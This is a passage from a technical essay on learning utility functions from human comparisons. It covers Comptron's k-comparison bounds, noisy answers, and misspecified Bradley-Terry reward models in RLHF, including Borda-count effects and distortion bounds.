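Measuring everything against the largest gap has a drawback that the rate does not reflect. If the sample includes one call from an ambulance crew that matters 20 times as much as a call from the clinic, the gaps for the clinic, friends and sales become 0.05, 0.015 and 0.005 on the new scale. With k = 16, Comptron rounds all three up to 0.125, so it treats a sales call as equal in importance to a call from the clinic. The guarantee still holds, but an error of 0.125 is now two and a half times the clinic's gap. To regain its earlier precision, the learner would need questions that cover 20 times as many calls. Samples with one extreme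 case are not unusual, so a designer may need either a very large k or intermediate cases to compare the small gaps with.

### When some rule makes no mistakes on the sample

Comptron's estimates are never too low, provided that the answers are correct. This allows a sharper bound than 2s + 2a. Let L_S(f) be the average utility that rule f loses through its mistakes on the sample, and let m(f) be the share of sampled situations that it gets wrong. Each mistake adds between 0 and 2/k too much to the estimated loss, so

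L_S(f̂) ≤ estimated loss of f̂ ≤ estimated loss of f* ≤ L_S(f*) + (2/k) · m(f*).

Adding the sampling error gives an excess risk of at most 2s + (2/k) · m(f*). The imprecision of the estimates matters only to the extent that the best rule makes mistakes. Always ringing is wrong for 40% of the patient's calls, so at k = 16 the second term is 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05.

If some rule in the class is right on every sampled situation, the second term disappears. That rule has an estimated loss of zero, so the rule the learner picks must too. Its true loss on the sample can't be higher than the estimate, so it is also zero. In this case of Bhatia and colleagues' Proposition 1, not knowing the utility function adds no loss on the sample. This holds even at k = 1, when the learner has to treat every gap as if it were 1.

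The learner also needs far fewer situations in this case, because the number needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². No single loss exceeds 1, so a rule whose expected loss is more than ε must have a positive loss in more than a fraction ε of situations. The argument for realizable learning then applies unchanged.

The estimates need to err upwards. If the learner took the bottom of each range instead, at k = 16 it would estimate the gap for a sales call as 0, and always ringing would appear to be a perfect rule. If the class also contained a rule that silenced only sales calls, the two rules would appear equally good, and the learner might pick the worse one, at a loss of 0.04 per call. The estimates are called lower ones in the printed proof of Proposition 1, but the argument works only with upper estimates, which Comptron produces.

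### Wrong answers

Binary search cannot recover from a mistake. If the patient wrongly says that eight calls from her friend are worth more than four from the clinic, Comptron discards every value below 0.5. Correct answers to the next two questions lower the estimate to 0.625, which is still more than twice the true gap. A longer search would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5.

Bhatia and colleagues therefore provide a second version, Rob-Comptron, for people who answer each question wrongly with probability at most η, where η is less than one half. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 when η = 0.1 and 25 when η = 0.4.

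Putting each question r times and going with the majority is enough to see where the factor comes from. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of r independent answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1 − 2η)²/2). For all 4,996 majorities in the earlier example to be right with 95% probability, it is enough to ask each question

r ≥ 2 ln(4,996/0.05) / (1 − 2η)²

times. At η = 0.1 that is 36 times. At η = 0.4 it is 576 times, or about 2.9 million answers in total.

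These figures assume that the errors are independent. Someone who misreads a question will probably misread it again, so asking the same person repeatedly may not help much. Asking 576 different people makes independence more plausible, but then the learner has to assume that they all share one utility function.

A fixed limit on the error rate is also a strong assumption for a binary search, because the search moves toward questions that are hard to answer. Gretta and Price (2023) observe in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that comparisons become much less reliable close to the target value. In their example, a toxicologist looks for the dose that kills half of a population, and each trial near that dose is close to a coin toss. The same is true of the patient if she follows the Bradley-Terry model, with total utility measured in the model's units. She gets the three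 questions about her friend right 83%, 60% and 65% of the time. If her true gap were 0.374, the last question would compare 2.99 with 3, and she would do little better than chance. No limit η below one half covers every such case.

An error there does little harm. If she says that 2.99 is more than 3, the estimate stays at 0.5, which is 0.126 too high instead of 0.001. Gretta and Price build this tolerance into the goal of the search. Each position has its own probability of a "yes", and these probabilities never decrease from one position to the next. The algorithm only has to find a place where the probability is within ε of a target such as 50%. They prove that a search over n positions needs about log₂(n)/C answers, where C is the amount of information in a single answer and shrinks roughly with ε². How close this place is to the true gap depends on how quickly the patient's errors become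 rarer as the totals move apart.

In theory, simple repetition uses slightly more comparisons than necessary, by a factor that grows with log log n. But in Gretta and Price's experiments it beat two earlier algorithms that avoid this factor, and their own algorithm did better only for searches over about 1,000 positions or more. Comptron searches k/2 positions, so a person would have to compare lists of about 2,000 decisions before Gretta and Price's algorithm did better than simple repetition.

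### Can people answer such questions?

Bhatia and colleagues describe a trade-off in which questions with a larger k allow more accurate learning but are harder for people to answer. Their guarantees assume that answers are equally reliable at every k. They leave to future work the case where answers become noisier or more biased as k grows. If the error rate rose quickly enough with k, increasing k could leave the learner worse off.

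*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), by Hiranandani and colleagues, provides some evidence about questions of this kind. It studies how to choose a performance measure for classifiers by asking people to compare two whole classifiers instead of two decisions. This is close to asking the unlimited oracle, because each classifier's record summarizes its decisions in many situations. If only two kinds of mistake matter, and all mistakes of one kind are equally bad, the learner has to find only one number. Binary search finds it to within ε in O(log(1/ε)) questions, however many situations the records cover. A person may answer wrongly when two classifiers are nearly equally good, and the error this adds grows with the square root of the difference she fails to notice.

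Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten people. The participants saw charts of two systems for diagnosing cancer and said which system they preferred. The charts showed how many patients out of 100, with and without cancer, each system classified correctly and incorrectly. After five rounds of four comparisons, the program estimated how much weight each participant gave to detecting a cancer relative to clearing a healthy patient. The ratio ranged from about 1.8 to about 31.

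Each participant then compared 15 random pairs. For nine of the ten, the estimated weight predicted at least 13 of the 15 answers, and for the tenth it predicted 11. When asked directly, all ten knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can answer comparisons that depend on a number they cannot state. But the study was very small, and its participants were aged 25 to 28. Ali and colleagues also had no baseline for the predictions, and a weight that simply favoured detecting cancers might have predicted many of the same answers. The method also treats all missed cancers as equally bad, whereas Comptron would need separate answers about each patient.

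Experimental economists have studied more directly whether people value a total correctly. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors" of them. For example, participants imagined 100 boxes, ten containing $25 and the rest empty. The lottery paid out the contents of one random box, while the mirror paid 10% of $25 for certain. Oprea found that people misjudged the mirrors in the same ways as the lotteries, and often as badly, as if they were distorting probabilities even though the mirrors involved none. If that is right, a k-comparison will suffer from the familiar biases of choice under risk even when all the outcomes it lists are certain.

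*Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (Banki and colleagues, 2025) disputes this finding. It reanalyzes the data and attributes the result to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. According to the blog Data Colada, the median valuations of the other 25% matched the expected value for mirrors but not for lotteries. Oprea contests the reanalysis in a reply. Both sides agree that most participants did badly at a sum with only two kinds of box in it, which is discouraging for anyone who designs k-comparisons. But if the critics are right, careful instructions could help a great deal, and it would be better to ask about totals than about lotteries.

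### Utilities that do not add up

Asking about totals also has a problem, because it makes people imagine all the situations happening. Missing four calls from the clinic in one afternoon is probably not four times as bad as missing one, since they would all be about the same test results. Comptron needs the patient to treat the four calls as unrelated occasions. The lottery wording ("one of these twelve calls will come, and you don't know which") avoids this problem but brings back any distortions specific to risk.

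For some people, no wording will help. Bhatia and colleagues allow u(x, y) to be any function, but they still require the value of a rule to be the average of its utilities in separate situations. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that many of the things people want from a decision rule don't have this form. Someone may want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, to leave nobody too badly off, or to treat like cases alike. Such a person's preference in one case depends on what the rule does in the others.

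A manager has two appointments to give out, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. Each can go to a patient from the north or the south of the town, and she cares only that each side gets one. She prefers "north, south" to "north, north", so if total utility is the sum of the two days' utilities, south must be the better choice on Tuesday. But she also prefers "south, north" to "south, south", which would make north better on Tuesday. No utility function u(x, y) that scores giving day x's appointment to side y, summed over both days, fits both preferences.

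Flanigan and Si show that ordinary comparisons can miss such a concern completely. If the manager has to say who should get Tuesday's appointment without knowing about Monday's, she may have no reason to favour either side, and the learner will conclude that she doesn't care. They prove that no set of ordinary comparisons can reveal the most strongly interdependent concerns, even to a learner that knows they might exist. The two questions above do reveal the manager's concern, because they are 2-comparisons and her answers contradict each other. A learner could use longer questions to test whether utilities add up before relying on them. Comptron doesn't do this, and would produce estimates for the manager as it would for anyone else.

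People may also be unable to answer. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who has to decide whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers. She has strong reasons on both sides, rather than no reason to prefer either, and may answer arbitrarily if forced to choose. This is likely to happen often with Comptron, which searches for the point at which one list begins to outweigh the other. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. Comptron would need a rule for interpreting such reports. If the patient is indifferent between eight calls from her friend and three from the clinic, her gap for the friend is about 0.375. If she is torn, she may be undecided about anything from two clinic calls to five, and her answers then show only that the gap is between 0.25 and 0.625.

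## What is the best that any learner could do with such questions?

Comptron's excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but the algorithm uses only a small part of what a person could tell it. For instance, it never compares two small gaps with each other. A learner that asked every possible k-comparison would have more information, but Bhatia and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learner can achieve an excess risk lower than some constant times 1/k.

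### A game against an opponent

They treat the problem as a game. The learner asks as many k-comparisons as it likes, receives truthful answers and picks a rule f̂. An opponent then picks the utility function, which only has to agree with all the answers. Let C be the set of utility functions that do, and let U_u(f) be the expected utility of rule f if the utility function is u. The best result the learner can secure is called the minimax risk:

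min over f̂ in F of max over u in C of [max{U_u(f) : f in F} − U_u(f̂)].

It is fair for the opponent to move last because any function in C could have been the true one all along. A guarantee that holds for every utility function must therefore hold for the one the opponent picks.

To see why the learner loses something, suppose that only a pharmacy and a school call the patient. Her phone should ring for both, but it has only two rules available, one that silences the pharmacy and one that silences the school. Let *r* be the pharmacy's gap divided by the school's. The only questions whose answers aren't obvious have her choose between *a* calls from the pharmacy and *b* calls from the school. She prefers to take the pharmacy's calls if *a* · *r* > *b*, so her answer shows whether *r* is above or below *b*/*a*.

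To learn anything about a ratio slightly below 1, the learner therefore needs a fraction b/a slightly below 1. Neither a nor b can exceed k, so the largest fraction below 1 is (k − 1)/k. As a result, all ratios strictly between 1 − 1/k and 1 produce the same answers.

Now let k = 10, and let 31 of every 61 calls come from the pharmacy and 30 from the school. The pharmacy's gap is 0.5. The school's gap is either 0.5 or 0.55, which makes the ratio either 1 or 0.91. (In the first case, the school's gap should really be a hair above 0.5. An exact tie would show up when the learner swapped the order of the lists.)

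| School's gap | Loss if the phone silences the pharmacy | Loss if it silences the school | Excess risk of the worse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15.5/61 | 15/61 | 1/122 |
| 0.55 | 15.5/61 | 16.5/61 | 1/61 |

If the learner silences the pharmacy, the opponent sets the school's gap to 0.5 and the learner loses 1/122 per call. If it silences the school, the opponent picks 0.55 and the learner loses 1/61. For a general k, with shares in the ratio 3k + 1 to 3k and a second gap of 0.5 × (1 + 1/k), the two losses are 1/(12k + 2) and 1/(6k + 1). Both losses shrink at a rate of 1/k. Even if the learner knew the exact share of calls from each caller and could ask questions forever, it would still face the same choice.

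These numbers are small, but the construction could be made harder for the learner. A 10-comparison has only ten places to share between the two callers, so the largest usable fraction below 1 is 4/5, and any ratio between 0.8 and 1 is possible. With the least favourable shares of calls, the unavoidable loss is just under 1/19, or just under 1/(2k − 1) for any even k. Comptron's guaranteed loss is about 1/k, plus sampling error, when the best rule is wrong about half the time. In cases like this one, a better algorithm could therefore at most halve the guaranteed loss, unless it picked its rule at random.

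Picking at random helps a little. If the learner silences the pharmacy with probability 2/3 and the school with probability 1/3, its expected loss is 1/183 whichever gap the opponent chooses. The opponent must choose without knowing the result of the draw.

### Losing on an easy problem

A method can be as good as possible in the worst case and still do badly on a problem that isn't hard. It is only guaranteed never to lose much more than 1/k, so it may lose that much where a different method would lose nothing. Proposition 2 in Bhatia and colleagues' paper shows that such problems exist.

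It is easy to build one for k = 20. Suppose the patient's calls come from a neighbour, a dentist and the clinic. One of the phone's two rules silences the neighbour, the other silences the dentist, and both let the clinic through.

| Caller | Share of calls | True gap | Comptron's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 50% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Dentist | 48% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Clinic | 2% | 1 | 1 |

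Comptron compares ten calls from the neighbour with one from the clinic, then ten from the dentist with one from the clinic. The clinic call outweighs the ten others both times, so Comptron learns only that both gaps are below 0.1, and it rounds each up to 0.1. The loss per call then appears to be 0.050 for silencing the neighbour and 0.048 for silencing the dentist, so Comptron silences the dentist. The true losses are 0.005 for the neighbour and 0.043 for the dentist, so the excess risk is 0.038, which is close to 1/k = 0.05.

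One more question would have avoided this. If the learner asks the patient to choose between two calls from the neighbour and one from the dentist, she picks the dentist. The learner can then infer that the dentist's gap is more than twice the neighbour's. Since the two call about equally often, the phone should silence the neighbour, and a learner that does so has no excess risk.

Bhatia and colleagues state the inequalities in their construction for k above 10, although the proposition covers every k above 2. This mismatch looks like a detail of the proof, since the example above can be adapted to smaller k if one gap is close to 0 and the other is just under 2/k, so that Comptron rounds both to the same number.

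### Guarantees for a particular problem

In both examples, the patient's answers leave many utility functions possible. For the neighbour and the dentist, the same rule is best under all of them, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. For the pharmacy and the school, which rule is best depends on which of the possible functions is the true one.

Bhatia and colleagues measure this with a local modulus of continuity. In calculus, a modulus of continuity limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given small amount. Here the input is the set of answers, which doesn't move at all, and the question is how much the learner can still lose. It is "local" because the set C depends on the true utility function. Write L_u(f) for the excess risk of rule f if u is the true utility function. A simple version of the modulus is then

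ω = max over u, v in C of min over f in F of ½ · [L_u(f) + L_v(f)].

Each pair of utility functions that can't be distinguished using the answers has a lowest average loss that a single rule can achieve across the two. The modulus is the largest of these losses over all such pairs.

No learner can guarantee a loss below ω. Whatever rule it picks, even at random, its average loss over the worst pair is at least ω, so it loses at least that much under one of the two functions. This is the idea behind a lower bound such as Theorem 4 in the paper, which applies to each problem separately instead of only to the hardest one. In the neighbour example, ω is zero. For the two gaps in the pharmacy table, silencing the pharmacy loses 1/122 in one case and nothing in the other, an average of 1/244.

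Theorem 5 is the matching upper bound, and it uses a learner that randomises. The learner works out which utility functions are consistent with the answers about its sample. It then assigns a probability p(f) to each rule so as to minimise its worst expected loss,

max over u in C of the sum over f of p(f) · L_u(f),

with the losses averaged over the sample, and draws a rule with those probabilities. The draw between the pharmacy and the school with odds of two to one was an example. As before, moving from the sample to the whole population adds a sampling error of at most 2s.

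The upper bound is somewhat higher than the lower bound. With the simple modulus, the lower bound for the pharmacy and the school is 1/244, while the randomising learner loses 1/183. When C contains just two functions, the learner's loss is at most twice the lower bound, because the larger of two losses is at most twice their average. With more functions, the learner has to guard against all of them at once, and a lower bound based on pairs of functions may understate the resulting loss. The upper bound also includes sampling error, which the lower bound omits.

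A more serious drawback is the number of questions. To know exactly which utility functions are possible, the learner may need the answer to every k-comparison on its sample. Bhatia and colleagues put the number at O(n^k), compared with O(n log k) for Comptron. For 100 calls and k = 4, n^k is 100 million and n log₂ k is 200, though Comptron's exact count is 298 questions. At ten seconds a question, the patient would need about 50 minutes to answer Comptron's questions and about 32 years to answer the other learner's.

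Most of those 100 million questions are probably redundant, because some answers imply others. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in which each of n items has a hidden weight and an oracle reports which of two permitted sets is heavier. If the weights are whole numbers up to B, O(nB log(nB)) questions are enough to sort all the permitted sets. For 100 items and weights up to 10, that is about 10,000 questions, ignoring the constant factor. However, the sets in those questions may contain far more than four items, so the saving comes partly from asking harder questions.

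Few researchers seem to have built directly on the agnostic framework. Bhatia's thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, includes it and also proposes another kind of richer question, in which people compare options on several criteria. Most related work makes stronger assumptions about utility or has a different goal. For example, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features. It finds that recovering the weights is generally harder than predicting the answers, but that choosing the questions makes recovering the weights considerably easier. *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles* (2026) recovers a hidden objective from comparisons between optimal solutions, but leaves unreliable answers to future work.

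### If longer questions get worse answers

The theory of k-comparisons is least complete for unreliable answers. Bhatia and colleagues' guarantees assume that the error rate η stays fixed as k grows. If η instead rises towards one half as the lists get longer, repeating each question and following the majority takes many more answers, since the number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)².

Suppose the error rate is ½ − 1/k. For a learner with 1,000 sampled calls, the following numbers are then enough to make all its majorities right with 95% probability.

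| k | Error rate | Largest error in a gap | Answers to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.5 | 89 |
| 16 | 43.75% | 0.125 | 1,474 |
| 64 | 48.4% | 0.031 | 24,266 |

Making the estimates 16 times more precise takes about 270 times as many answers to each question. In the noiseless theory, the same improvement adds only four steps to each binary search.

A learner with a limited budget can also do worse by asking longer questions. With 1,500 answers to each question, it can rely on the majority answer at k = 16, but at k = 64 about 11% of the majorities would be wrong. Each gap takes five search questions, so about 45% of the searches would include at least one mistake, and a mistake on the first question can cause a larger error than all the rounding at k = 16.

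The error rate might rise faster still. If the margin 1 − 2η halved with every situation added to the list, going from k = 16 to k = 32 would multiply the number of answers needed by more than four billion. If people guess beyond a certain length, η is one half and repeating the question doesn't help. The learner's precision is then limited to that of the longest question people answer better than chance. Bias is worse, because more answers then only make the learner more confident in the wrong result.

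Under some models, longer questions get better answers. If the patient follows the Bradley-Terry model for total utility, she correctly prefers three calls from the clinic to eight from her friend 65% of the time, because the totals are 3 and 2.4. With ten times as many calls from each, the totals become 30 and 24, so she should be right 99.8% of the time. This is hard to believe, because choosing between thirty calls and eighty is hardly easier than choosing between three and eight. If instead her uncertainty grows in proportion to the totals, as it does when people judge weights or brightness, making the question ten times longer doesn't change how often she is right. A designer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to short questions and uses it to predict the answers to long ones could therefore greatly overestimate how accurate those answers will be.

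### What people can compare

The difficulty of a question probably depends less on k than on how many different things the person has to keep in mind. Comptron's search questions contain only two kinds of situation, however long the lists are, so they can be put briefly, as in "Thirty-two of these or five of those?" The learner that asks every k-comparison also has to ask about k different situations at once, and would probably get wrong answers much more often.

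The cancer-diagnosis study by Ali and colleagues used questions of the simpler kind, and its participants agreed that comparing two charts was easier than putting a number on how bad each mistake would be. The presentation still mattered, because after a few rounds they tended to look at only one of the two charts that described each system. They also said the task would have been easier if someone had first described what each mistake would mean for a patient, which a bare list of decisions would also leave out.

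Bundles of different things are harder to assess, and the best evidence comes from course allocation. Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested a mechanism in which business students state a value for each course and can adjust the total for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. In a series of choices between whole schedules, the students on average preferred those they received under the new mechanism to those from the auction the school had been using. So people can describe the value of a bundle well enough for a computer to find them a better one.

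This doesn't show that they could answer k-comparisons reliably. The study treats the students' choices between schedules as the standard of accuracy, so it can't measure how often those choices were mistaken. The students were also choosing courses to take together. Pairwise adjustments are useful for this because the value of a schedule is not just the sum of the values of its courses, whereas Comptron requires the values of separate situations to add up.

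Health researchers ask the public questions that look more like very long k-comparisons. In the survey behind *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China*, some participants had to say which of two health programmes would bring the greater total benefit to the population. If each programme helped a thousand people, this would be a 2,000-comparison with two kinds of entry. Most questions were simpler and asked which of two health states was healthier. Participants saw one pair three times so that the researchers could check whether their answers were consistent.

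Questions about numbers of people can also test whether someone's answers are consistent. *Trading people versus trading time* describes interviews about paraplegia, severe shortness of breath and moderate leg pain. Suppose someone thinks that curing one person of paraplegia is worth as much as curing ten of shortness of breath, and that curing one person of shortness of breath is worth as much as curing five of leg pain. If utilities are additive, she should value one cure for paraplegia as much as 50 cures for leg pain. If she says 20, no assignment of utility gaps fits all three answers. Comptron doesn't ask such sets of three questions, but adding a few would take little effort.

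To choose k, a designer would need to know how quickly errors increase as lists of the same two kinds of situation get longer, and as the number of kinds increases. No published experiment seems to have measured either, so the best k for real people is unknown.

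## What does a preference model learn when people do not answer as it assumes?

Developers who tune chatbots on human feedback usually rely on ordinary comparisons instead of k-comparisons. They pool many people's answers and fit a single reward function to them under the Bradley-Terry model, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. If the model is true, the fitted rewards approach the real ones as answers accumulate. But people disagree, and some differences are easier to see than others, so the model is usually false. The fitted rewards still converge as the data grow, but what they converge to depends partly on which questions the developer asked.

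### The closest model in the class

Suppose a share p of people prefer the first of two options, and the model gives this answer a probability of q. With many answers, the average log-likelihood of an answer approaches

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is highest at q = p. For any other q it falls short of the maximum by

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true answers and the predicted ones. With several options, maximum likelihood therefore ends up with the rewards r that minimise

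Σ wᵢⱼ · D(pᵢⱼ‖qᵢⱼ).

The sum runs over pairs of options, wᵢⱼ is the share of questions about options i and j, and qᵢⱼ is the Bradley-Terry probability that someone prefers i to j, given the rewards r. If some set of rewards reproduces every pᵢⱼ, the sum reaches zero whatever the shares are. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and pairs with larger shares get more weight.

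The same thing happens with any likelihood. Huber in 1967 and White in 1982 proved that, under some regularity conditions, maximum likelihood under a false model converges to the member of the class with the smallest divergence from the truth, called the pseudo-true value, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) recounts. White also gave conditions under which the estimates are approximately normally distributed around this value, according to *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018). A standard error therefore measures how far the estimate typically falls from the pseudo-true value, and it can shrink to zero while the pseudo-true value stays just as far from the truth. The textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that this is dangerous if the researcher wanted to know something other than the pseudo-true value.

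*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a simulation of this for Bradley-Terry, using one set of answers that followed the model and another that violated it without changing the limit of the fitted rewards. As the samples grew, the fitted rewards approached that limit for both sets, but the predicted probabilities stayed further from the truth for the second.

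### Three dishes

Suppose a canteen can serve only one of three dishes. Its customers fall into two groups, and everyone truthfully says which of two dishes they prefer.

| Dish | Utility to 60% of customers | Utility to 40% of customers | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

If the canteen asks only about A and B, 60% of customers choose A. The fitted reward is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher for A than for B, which reproduces this split exactly. The canteen serves A and loses 0.34 in utility per customer compared with serving B.

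If it asks about all three pairs equally often, the fit puts B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C.

| Question | Customers who choose the first dish | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 60% | 42% |
| A or C? | 60% | 78% |
| B or C? | 100% | 82% |

The canteen now serves B, which is the right dish, even though all three predictions are wrong and the model predicts the wrong majority between A and B. With the same customers, the model ranks A first if questions about A and B make up more than half of the total and B first if they make up less than half, when the remaining questions are divided equally between the other two pairs.

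A good fit does not show that the model is correct either. If the canteen asks only "A or B?" and "A or C?", the model can fit the answers to both questions perfectly by rating A 0.41 above each of the others. It then rates B and C as equally good, even though every customer prefers B to C. To detect that the model is false, the canteen must also ask "B or C?", so that the questions form a loop. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to C.

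*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes how rewards are fitted to log-odds that don't add up in this way. When answers are close to coin tosses, the fitted rewards are a weighted least-squares approximation to the log-odds, with each question weighted by how often it is asked. The approximation discards the part of the log-odds that doesn't sum to zero around a loop of comparisons, so it can rank the best of three items below the second best.

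A fitted preference model can rank the wrong option first even when all the answers come from one person. Suppose a tenant is choosing between three flats. B and C are identical flats in the same building, except that C costs more. A is slightly better than both, but it is on the other side of town and hard to compare with them. She picks A over B 52% of the time, A over C 53% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, so in each pair she usually picks the better flat. If a letting website asks her about all pairs equally often, the model fitted to her answers still ranks B above A, because she picks B over C so often.

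### Borda count

When all pairs are equally common, the fitted model ranks options by the share of their comparisons they won. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, since otherwise a small change to its reward would raise the likelihood. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. In the canteen, the shares are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B ranks first.

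Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training produces it whenever the answers depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering, their mood, or the criterion they were told to apply. The proof assumes uniformly sampled pairs, unlimited data and a slightly regularised fit that can give any reward to any option. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the link between the two rankings to work from 2009.

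The Borda count depends on how many alternatives an option beats, not by how much. The majority values dish B at 0.9 but prefers it to only one of the two other dishes, so they contribute to its score as if they valued it at 0.5. The canteen's success with equally common pairs was partly luck, because if the majority grows from 60% to 70%, A wins 70% of its comparisons and B only 65%. A then comes first, although its mean utility is 0.70 and B's is 0.93.

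Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The information is a minor inconvenience to them and very valuable to the poorer minority, but training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

Some kinds of hidden context are harmless. If the hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to the utility of each option, the fitted model ranks the options by mean utility under a mild further condition. This describes a person with a single utility function who makes equally large errors about every option, but not a population that is divided about some options and agrees about others.

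No fitting method can solve this problem in general. Suppose the canteen's majority values the dishes at 1, 0.1 and 0, and its minority values them at 0.8, 1 and 0.9. Everyone gives the same answers as before, but A now has a mean utility of 0.92 and B has 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm that sees only such comparisons gets the ranking by mean utility wrong for some population.

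The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone is truthful and all pairs are compared equally often, the canteen serves B, which is worth 0.9 to the majority. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B wins 40% of its comparisons while A still wins 60%. The canteen then serves A, so the majority gain 0.1 each and the minority lose all their utility. The mean utility falls from 0.94 to 0.60.

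### Fitting a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model should estimate a whole distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In the simpler of their two versions, each response a has a mean μ(a) and a variance σ²(a), and the probability that someone prefers a to b is

Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ²(a) + σ²(b)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the range of utilities into evenly spaced values and estimates a probability for each. A wide distribution is a warning that people judged the response by different standards.

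Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models had no information about which criterion applied to each comparison. To measure hidden context, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in utility the response itself explains. For the normal-distribution version, this was 89% on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined, so the method detected that something was missing.

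They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, for harmless prompts, the model gives the higher score to the response that people judged more helpful.

| Model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
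|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

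The improvement came from scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution, which is close to the lowest score it would get under any of the standards. Estimating a distribution did not help by itself, since both distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary model when scored by their means. Using the first percentile is sensible when one of the standards is safety, but it could backfire for the college chatbot, because people disagree about content like the grant information. The experiment tested only the scores, not chatbots trained on them.

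The method also makes a false assumption, because its formula treats the utilities of a and b as independent draws, as if one person had judged a and another had judged b. The same person judges both, so the model can get the correlation between the two utilities wrong. And since the comparisons don't determine the mean utilities, no estimated distribution can be relied on to give the correct means.

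### How much utility can be lost?

The canteen's customers never make mistakes, so their answers, unlike Bradley-Terry ones, give no hint of how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same reliability β for everybody. They then ask how far a training method can fall short on average across the population. The distortion of a method is

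(highest mean utility of any allowed policy) / (mean utility of the policy the method produces),

taken for the least favourable population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the utility they could have had.

They prove that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

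If people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, then β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. The proof uses a population in which a minority has much stronger preferences than the rest. Suppose about 19% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority chooses its favourite 99% of the time and the majority chooses against it 61% of the time, so across the whole population every comparison comes out at 50%. The minority's favourite has a mean utility of about 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for each of the others, but people's answers don't distinguish it from them. With many responses to choose from, any method is likely to miss it.

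The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of an answer only about four times as far from 50%. The logistic curve flattens out, so strong preferences count for less than they should. If the probability were linear in the utility difference, counting wins would identify the best response.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound exactly. It fits no reward function. Instead it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let π be the policy it finds, let π* be the best allowed policy, and write U for mean utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, so that

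P(π beats π*) − ½ ≤ β · [U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π*)], where ℓ = (1/2β) · (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β)).

The left side is at least zero, because π* can't beat π more than half the time. So U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the same expression as the lower bound.

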